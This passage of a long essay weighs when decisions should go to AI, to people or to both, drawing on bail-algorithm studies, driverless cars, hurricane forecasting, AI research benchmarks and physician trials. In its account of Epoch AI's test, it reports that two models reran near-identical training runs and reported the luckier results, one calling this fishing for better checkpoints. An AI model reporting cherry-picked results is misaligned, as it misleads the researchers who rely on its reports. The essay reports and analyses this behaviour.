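Testing the program was harder than training it, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Released defendants with similar records may not show how jailed ones would have behaved, because a judge could have jailed someone over something that never entered the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

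The team got around this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 miss court. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80, of whom 11 miss court. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and selects the top ten for jail. According to the court files, six of those ten missed court, so 80 defendants remain free and eight of them miss court. The program has released as many people as the stricter judge, with three fewer missing court, and every outcome in the calculation was observed. The method works only if the two judges see similar defendants, so the team compared judges at the same courthouse over the same period.

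Kleinberg and colleagues used real case files to compare a program's bail decisions with those of judges. Starting from the decisions of the most lenient fifth of judges, the program could reduce missed court dates by as much as the next most lenient fifth did while jailing only about half as many extra people. Judges had also released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

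The best-known results come from a broader simulation in which the program decides every case. They suggest that the city could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the program sometimes releases people whom the judges jailed, and the team had to estimate whether those people would have missed court.

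The team also used Dawes's method, training a second program to predict what a judge would decide. Its decisions were better than the judges' own. If judges had been making good use of information outside the file, a program that imitated them from the file alone should have made worse decisions. So even here, part of the advantage came from removing noise.

The rest is partly due to the amount of information, though not in the way premise 1 describes. A judge can read a defendant's whole record but cannot learn from the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of earlier cases, and judges rarely hear how even their own cases turned out. The program's advantage came from learning from more cases, which matters most where records are plentiful and outcomes are clear.

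### Driving, hurricanes and research in 2026

Driving has a clear outcome and gives no one time to think. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its crash record over more than 270 million driverless miles with that of similar human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone.

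California nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The cars are much safer than human drivers on average, but in an unusual situation they did something hardly any person would do.

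Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a similar success in forecasting. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The center's staff have been able to consult AI models since June 2025, so the model outperformed people who already had some help from machines.

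*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has overtaken experts fastest on bounded, well-specified tasks whose results someone can check. Two recent tests of AI doing AI research suggest that these conditions matter.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On each of eight research problems, a model or a human expert chose and described experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone and reported the results, so that programming skill didn't affect the score. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

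Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than 24 researchers with relevant experience at making real choices under uncertainty. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The problems had a fast, reliable score to optimize, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts might also have done worse on the harder version, which they never tried. The models were also worse at telling real improvements from luck. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller gain. Anthropic's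 Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

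Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance alone gives such runs a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method has no effect. Two newer models had the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it.

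The tests set different tasks and compared the models with different human work. TasteVal's experts spent at most 40 hours of computing on a problem they had just met, and neither they nor the models produced a component new to the literature. Epoch AI compared its models with a method good enough to publish, which is a high bar because most research ideas fail. So the models can be better than most experts at improving a result on a given problem and still fall well short of the best human inventions. Similarly, in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

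### Three conditions for a fair comparison

A machine can outscore people in a comparison and still make worse decisions in use. One reason is that the score may omit some of the decision's goals. By Waymo's account, none of the freeway incidents injured anyone, so a count of injury crashes would exclude them, even though they happened in lanes the police had closed. Similarly, a bail judge who seems bad at predicting missed court dates may really have been trying to prevent violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that their simulated gains extended to violent crime, and that the program could achieve them while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

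A benchmark can also underrate a machine by scoring it against the wrong target. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models compare proposals for AI safety research and are scored on whether they agree with experienced researchers, who themselves agree with the benchmark's labels only about 77% of the time. A model that correctly rated an idea as promising would lose marks if the researchers disliked it. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the experiments.

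The test cases must also resemble the cases the machine will be used on. Suppose a program gets 90% of ordinary blood-thinner cases right but only 40% of unusual ones, while a doctor gets 80% of both. At a hospital where 5% of cases are unusual, the program is right 87.5% of the time, which is better than the doctor. At a specialist clinic where 30% are unusual, the same program is right only 75% of the time, which is worse. A hospital would need to know its own share of unusual cases before relying on the first result.

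Finally, the comparison has to include what the person knows that the machine does not. In Meehl's own example, now known as the broken-leg case, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. Anyone who knows about the leg can see that he will stay at home, and should overrule the formula.

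Many of the studies that Dawes relied on could not detect this kind of knowledge. He claimed that people had never beaten a formula when both worked from the same recorded facts. That comparison is a good test of who combines facts better, but it excludes what people observe for themselves. If the doctor deciding about the blood thinner had only the written record, she could not notice that her patient is unsteady on his feet. Margondai and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues.

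People often misjudge when an unusual fact justifies overruling a formula. Dawes recalled a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer errors overall. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides more systematic evidence from bail decisions, where judges could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of them were less accurate than the algorithm would have been, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, and they seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Such private information can be valuable, but judges who have it do not always use it well.

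### A better forecast is not always a better decision

A forecast affects a decision only if it changes what someone does. Suppose evacuating a town costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, including deaths and injuries, if a hurricane hit. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit is above 10%. If a better model raises the estimate from 30% to 45%, the town should evacuate either way, but raising it from 6% to 15% could save many lives. An average improvement in accuracy does not measure how often a better forecast would change the decision.

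Many decisions also require predicting what an action would change, not just what will happen without it. This is easy for bail, because a defendant in jail can't skip court. It is harder for prescribing, because the patient at greatest risk of a stroke is not necessarily the one a blood thinner would help most. The drug's effect is hard to learn from past records, since each patient either took it or did not, and doctors chose who took it. A program could predict strokes better than any cardiologist and still be a poor guide to prescribing unless its makers had also used randomised trials or something close to them.

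Even with perfect predictions of both outcomes, the right choice depends on the patient's preferences. Suppose the drug would cut this patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2%, and raise his risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. If he thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, the benefit is 3 × 2 = 6 and the harm is 2, so he should take it. If he thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the benefit is 3 and the harm is 2 × 2 = 4, so he should not. A program could collect his preferences and do this arithmetic as well as the doctor could, but without them it will apply somebody else's.

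Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in which people failed to separate these questions. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points, but were not asked which one the city should buy.

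The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The city council adopted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped attackers more reliably than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously. Denver was lucky that one bullet was better on every point. If the most effective bullet had also been the most harmful, the council could have used more accurate ballistics ratings to see exactly what it was trading away, but it would still have had to choose between stopping attackers and limiting injuries.

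## Does a person advised by AI do better than the AI alone?

Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right alone, an AI gets 85%, and the person gets 80% with the AI's advice. This is augmentation, because the advice improves the person's score, but not synergy, because the AI alone still does better. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal reasons should care about the ten-point gain from the advice, while one that is free to choose should also consider that the AI alone would score five points higher.

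Premise 4 is that a person advised by the AI would do worse than the AI alone. Testing it requires comparing the two. Many experiments omit this comparison, so a tool can look successful even when its users would have done better by letting it decide.

Experiments also measure performance in different ways, such as percentage correct, time taken or graders' ratings. To average them, researchers convert each difference between two groups into a common unit, *Hedges' g*:

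g = J × (M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>2</sub>) / s

Here M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' mean scores, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 for two groups of 25. If scores in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the assisted person beats the unassisted one (g = 0.49) and trails the AI (g = −0.25). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

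### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

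That second average combines cases where people were better than the AI with cases where the AI was better. In the first group, the combination of the two outperformed both, beating the people alone by 0.46. In the second, it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Premise 3 assumes that the machine decides better, so an argument for delegation should use the 0.54 figure, which supports premise 4 much more strongly than the overall average does.

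In one experiment in the collection, people advised by AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The interface was the same for both tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this. A lack of room to improve on the AI can hardly explain the hotel result, because if the people and the AI had made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time.

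The kind of task mattered too. About 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and there the person and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks such as writing or making images they did 0.19 better, though with only 34 effects this could be chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

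The second figure rests on only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, because the rest came without a score for the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of the collection therefore has no bearing on premise 4, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. The experiments also differed so much from one another that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

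Comparing the combination with whichever of people or AI scored higher slightly exaggerates the loss. Suppose people, AI and the combination would all score 80% in the long run. In a small experiment, people might score 83% and the AI 77% by luck, so the combination's 80% would count as a three-point loss. This matters when people and AI are about equally good, but it can't explain much of the loss when the AI is far ahead.

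Relative ability mattered again in the new data. AI helped people most where it was better than they were, and its lead was larger in decisions than in creative work. People and AI together also did better, by both measures, when they handled different parts of the task. The 2024 collection included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped.

The finding about division of labour is promising but tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The finding is also an odd argument against delegation, because dividing the work means delegating part of the decision. If the program estimates the patient's risk of a stroke and the doctor finds out what the patient fears, each settles part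 of the decision without the other reviewing it.

AI agents did nearly all of the new analysis. Starting from 15,495 records, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the remaining papers and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small, and they acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

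The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which is a bigger limitation for anyone deciding in late 2026. Publication takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind the current ones. If synergy still depends on people being better than the AI at a task, it will become rarer as models improve, because people will be better at fewer tasks.

### Radiologists and physicians

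In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. This average hid opposite effects, since the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal's team concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to combine the predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

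Physicians using a chatbot had a similar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders, without knowing who had written each answer, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

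The physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it could outscore them by a wide margin on its own. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The physicians may also have clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct advice. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

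In a second trial, members of the same team gave 92 physicians five cases about managing a patient's care. This time, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that the assisted physicians still did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

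*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve the way physicians and the AI worked together. It used the first trial's scoring and format with 70 physicians, but set up GPT-4 in advance as a diagnostic partner. Physicians pasted in the whole case, so they didn't have to write a prompt. The program gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, and pointed out where the two disagreed. One group saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and scored 85%. The other group answered first and then consulted the AI, which raised their score from 75% to 82%.

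The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither group differed significantly from the AI, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers, too few to rule out a gap of several points. The assisted physicians came much closer to the AI than those in the first trial had. This suggests the earlier gap depended partly on how people used the chatbot, though the new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

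In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. They got 521 of the 736 answers right (70.8%) at first and 608 (82.6%) after seeing the advice.

The published counts imply that the AI's answer was right 644 times (87.5%). The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors, but they also finished with a wrong answer 67 times when the AI was right, usually because they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. They were therefore right 608 times (644 + 31 − 67). If they had accepted every AI answer, they would have got 36 more right, but they would also have made the 31 errors they avoided. Those errors might matter more than the average suggests if they were the dangerous ones.

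The table gives the scores from the trials that reported a score for the AI alone. The first three rows are scores for the quality of a written diagnosis, and the last is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
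| Everett and colleagues, AI opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, found that physicians diagnosed 49.4% of rare-disease cases correctly with a specialised model and internet search, compared with 28.0% for physicians who had only the search. That is a large benefit for patients who might otherwise wait years for a diagnosis. The comparison shows augmentation, meaning that physicians did better with the model than without it, but it does not show whether they did better than the model alone.

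In the trial with the most realistic cases, access to AI improved physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models alone. The cases were electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026), specialists rated thousands of possible actions in 100 such cases adapted from real ones. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

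The physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Some of these omissions may not have been mistakes. The scoring penalises a plan for omitting any appropriate action, including counselling and follow-up that a busy doctor might take for granted. This favours a model that lists everything. However, the instructions asked physicians for complete plans in nearly the same words as the prompt for the models.

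Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation the AI gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as it was used in the study. So the physicians knew useful things that were missing from GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.4 might have supplied some of them if given a better prompt, so the calculation doesn't show that the combined plans would beat the AI at its best.

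In the same study, a model could also improve another model's plan by reviewing it, provided that a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, presumably because they made different mistakes. Even a doctor who improves an AI's plan may therefore improve it less than a second AI would, and a hospital considering delegation could reasonably compare the two options.

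### A team that beat its AIs

People can add more than this when a task suits them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. The teams therefore did better than someone who used only the AIs but always knew which one to believe, which is a harder test than beating the better AI overall. They also found the right answer in some cases where the players and both AIs were all wrong at first.

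These players were weaker than the AIs, so based on the 2024 meta-analysis, one would expect the combination to do worse than the AI alone. One difference is that the question writers deliberately exploited the separate weaknesses of people and AI, such as models' trouble with indirect cultural references and people's trouble recalling precise facts. In many ordinary decisions, the person and the AI find the same cases hard, so neither can do much to correct the other.

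The players also seemed to recognize when they didn't know the answer. They had no answer, or little confidence in their own, in about half of the cases, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. They could watch the AIs perform over several rounds and discuss with their teammates which one to trust. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% during the tournament. A physician who works through six cases in an hour, without learning whether her answers were right, has little chance to improve in this way.

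Most of the gain over a single AI apparently came from choosing well between two of them. Always choosing the right AI would add 18 percentage points to the accuracy of picking one at random, whereas including the players' own first answers raised the chance that at least one answer was right only from 77.6% to 81.2%. A program might also learn to choose between the AIs, though the tournament did not test whether a third model could. It would need more than the stated confidence scores, since teams that followed them were right only 52% of the time.

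In another part of the same tournament, players could delegate outright by letting an AI answer by itself before anyone else. A wrong answer lost the team points and its chance at the question, and players could mute an AI they distrusted. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, although most decisions to mute came too late. People helped here by deciding when the AI could act, without checking each answer.

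The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by late-2026 standards. Individual agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly, and a team could add much less to an AI that was right 95% of the time. The result is good evidence that premise 4 does not always hold, but weak evidence that it fails for today's best models on ordinary decisions.

### What laboratory cases leave out

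Defenders of human judgment can reply that these experiments, like many of the studies Dawes relied on, exclude what people observe for themselves, such as a patient's unsteadiness. Goh and colleagues similarly note that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, and that the trial did not test interviewing patients or understanding the setting in which they receive care. They warn against reading the result as support for autonomous diagnosis by AI.

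The radiologist experiment partly supports the reply, since the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy while the AI's predictions on average did not. The "AI alone" in these trials also relied on people who had examined the patient and decided what to write down. A score of 92% on their summaries is evidence for delegating the reasoning that comes after the examination and note-taking, but not the whole consultation.

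How much missing context would it take to reverse the result? Go back to the AI that scores 85% and the assisted person who scores 80%. Suppose that in some fraction c of real cases, the right answer depends on something only the person can see. If the AI gets all of those cases wrong and the assisted person still gets 80% of them right, the person is worth keeping when

80 > 85 × (1 − c)

which holds when c is above about 6%. If the AI gets half of those cases right anyway, c has to exceed about 14%. Either figure is plausible for a doctor who examines her own patients. For a specialist who answers electronic consultations, c may be close to zero, because she usually has only the written record. That makes the result from Wu and colleagues harder to dismiss.

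This arithmetic assumes that people use what they see as well as they use the written facts. The bail judges described earlier had information that the algorithm lacked, yet most of them made worse decisions than it recommended when they overruled it. Interruptions and time pressure in real work could also make assisted people perform worse than they do in a quiet trial.

Even a trial in a real clinic can leave the question open. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change their patients' short-term outcomes. Patients may need longer to benefit, or the better decisions may have mattered less to their health than the graders' scores suggested. A five-point difference on written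 cases, whether it favours the AI alone or the doctor with AI, could therefore mean little for patients.

The doctor can also give the AI context. Once she has noticed that her patient is unsteady, she can type it into the record, and the program can take it into account along with everything else. Her observation then helps the AI alone as much as it helps her, and the research on formulas suggests that she may be worse at combining it with the other facts. The program still lacks anything she noticed but did not think to record, or could not put into words. To measure how much this missing information matters, researchers could have physicians examine real patients, write down everything they consider relevant, and make final decisions with the AI's advice. They could then compare those decisions with the decisions of an AI that had read the physicians' notes.

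## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

An AI that does better than people on average may still do worse on some kinds of cases. If a hospital can recognise those cases in advance and send only them to a doctor, this selective automation can get more decisions right than either full automation or having a doctor review every case. The gain depends on how much better doctors are at those cases and how reliably the hospital can identify them.

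### When is a case worth a person's time?

The oldest rule for dividing cases comes from machines that read printed characters. In work published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow considered a machine that could leave a character to a person. Suppose a misread character costs $10 and having a person read one costs 50 cents. Under Chow's *reject rule*, the machine refers a character whenever the chance of a misreading is above 0.50/10, or 5%. The rule assumes that every referral costs the same, which is reasonable if people can nearly always read the character.

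Doctors make mistakes too, and they may find the same patients difficult that the program does. *Learning to defer*, an approach that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel named in 2018, therefore compares the machine with the person. From records of past cases, a program estimates how likely each of them is to be right about a new one. It should pass the case to the person when

(p<sub>person</sub> − p<sub>AI</sub>) × S > c

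where p<sub>person</sub> and p<sub>AI</sub> are those two probabilities, S is how much more a right decision is worth than a wrong one, and c is the cost of the person's time.

High stakes alone don't justify a referral under this rule. If the program has a 60% chance of being right about a patient and the doctor has a 55% chance, referring the case to the doctor makes a mistake more likely, which does more harm when the stakes are high.

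Suppose a hospital has 1,000 blood-thinner cases, of which 700 are routine and 300 are difficult. The program gets 97% of the routine cases right and 60% of the difficult ones. Doctors who see its advice get 90% of the routine cases right and 75% of the difficult ones.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Difficult cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program decides everything | 679 | 180 | 859 |
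| Doctors decide everything, with advice | 630 | 225 | 855 |
| Program decides routine cases, doctors the rest | 679 | 225 | 904 |

Dividing the cases gets 45 more right than the program alone. A comparison of averages would miss this gain because the first two totals are almost equal. If each review costs $50, the 300 reviews cost $15,000, or $333 per extra correct decision, so dividing the cases is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than that. Paying doctors to review the routine cases as well would cost another $35,000 and add 49 mistakes.

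Suppose a new version of the program gets 98% of the routine cases and 72% of the difficult ones right, while the doctors do no better. The program alone gets 902 right and selective automation gets 911. The gain has fallen from 45 to nine, and each extra right decision costs about $1,667. Once the program reaches 75% on the difficult cases, sending them all to doctors no longer produces any extra right decisions.

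Finer sorting could restore some of the gain. Perhaps 100 of the difficult patients take an unusual combination of drugs, and the new program gets only 56% of those cases right while doctors get 85%. On the other 200, the program gets 80% right and doctors get 70%. Sending only the 100 to doctors gets 931 cases right, 29 more than the program alone, and requires a third of the reviews needed to send all 300. Finding small groups like this one becomes more important as machines improve, and it takes detailed records of where people and the program each do well.

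### An experiment in dividing cases

The hospital in this example knows everyone's accuracy in advance, which real organisations rarely do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to measure accuracy and applies it to fact-checking. The latest version, from August 2026, also estimates how newer AI would change the results.

Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If it decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below, so its chance of being right is max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.8 that is 80%, and at x = 0.3 it is 70%. V(x) is the chance that a person who has seen x answers correctly. To get the most answers right, people should decide the cases where V(x) is higher than max{x, 1 − x}, and the AI should decide the others.

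Someone who reasoned perfectly would never score below max{x, 1 − x}, because they could copy the AI's answer. So in this framework, automation can improve accuracy only where people use the AI's advice badly.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone told "70%" must be equally accurate whether that is the AI's estimate for this statement or an average over statements the AI rated at 50% and 90%. If the assumption holds, researchers can measure V once and use it to predict the accuracy of any way of dividing the cases.

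In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw the probability (x) that OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave to it being true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer. They got 73.5% right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. When GPT-4o was undecided (x = 0.5), people got 62% right, compared with 50% for the AI. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have got more right by copying GPT-4o. So premise 4, that a person with the machine's help does worse than the machine alone, was true for the statements GPT-4o was confident about and false for the rest.

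In September, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table compares their accuracy with the accuracy the team had predicted from the first stage.

| Policy | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people get no estimate for the individual statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
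| People decide everything and see one of three levels (roughly "likely false", "uncertain", "likely true") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 percentage points, and beat people who decided every case with its advice by 2.6. Most of the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Advice helped substantially only when people had to decide every case. Dividing the cases also saved time, because nobody looked at the statements the AI decided. Averaged over all statements, people spent 20 seconds per statement under the best policy, compared with about 45 seconds when they decided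 everything with the exact estimate.

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. People without advice did somewhat better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also a little easier for people. That violates the assumption behind V, but not by enough to change which policies did best.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that people did worse than an AI whose estimate they could see mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Statements that participants rated as certainly false were true 29% of the time. The team estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on a model of how people form beliefs, and the analysis was not preplanned. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the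 AI's estimate was certain than when it favored neither answer, but this seems to have made their own information only slightly worse.

The radiologists in Nikhil Agarwal's earlier experiment gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved, but they did not overrate their own reading of the X-ray. They might therefore benefit from learning how often the AI is right, whereas the fact-checkers might benefit from learning how often they themselves are wrong.

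Since V describes people, not the AI, the team could estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting more people. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with access to web search, and combined its estimates with the V they had measured in 2024.

| | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
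| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but the gain from dividing the cases would be less than half a percentage point, compared with more than two points with GPT-4o. People would have to review roughly 40 statements for each additional right answer, about twice as many as with GPT-4o. Letting people decide every case would produce worse results than letting Sol decide them all.

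This estimate assumes that people would treat a probability from Sol as they treated one from GPT-4o. Sol is also probably more than 86.4% accurate, because when the team checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved statements whose official label was wrong or ambiguous. More importantly, the participants were amateurs checking facts that Sol could look up. A doctor who has examined her patient has information that the program lacks, so her V could stay above the program's accuracy for many more cases.

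### When two opinions rest on the same evidence

People can also misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and a program each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5%. If both flag it using unrelated evidence, the chance is about 83%. But if the program based its flag on the same blood test the doctor had already read, its agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, although a doctor who overlooks the shared evidence will believe it is 83%.

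This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. It matters most when *information overlap* is high. Overlap is the share of the AI's information about a case that the person already has. If the AI uses ten facts and the doctor knows seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the source of the disease figures for unrelated evidence, analyses how overlap affects who should decide.

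In their model, a person and an AI estimate some quantity, such as a patient's risk of a stroke, and the aim is to minimise the average squared error. The *precision* of a piece of information is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means better information. Let τ<sub>0</sub> be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone shares, τ<sub>H</sub> that of the person's own information, and τ<sub>A</sub> that of the AI's. With overlap λ, the errors are:

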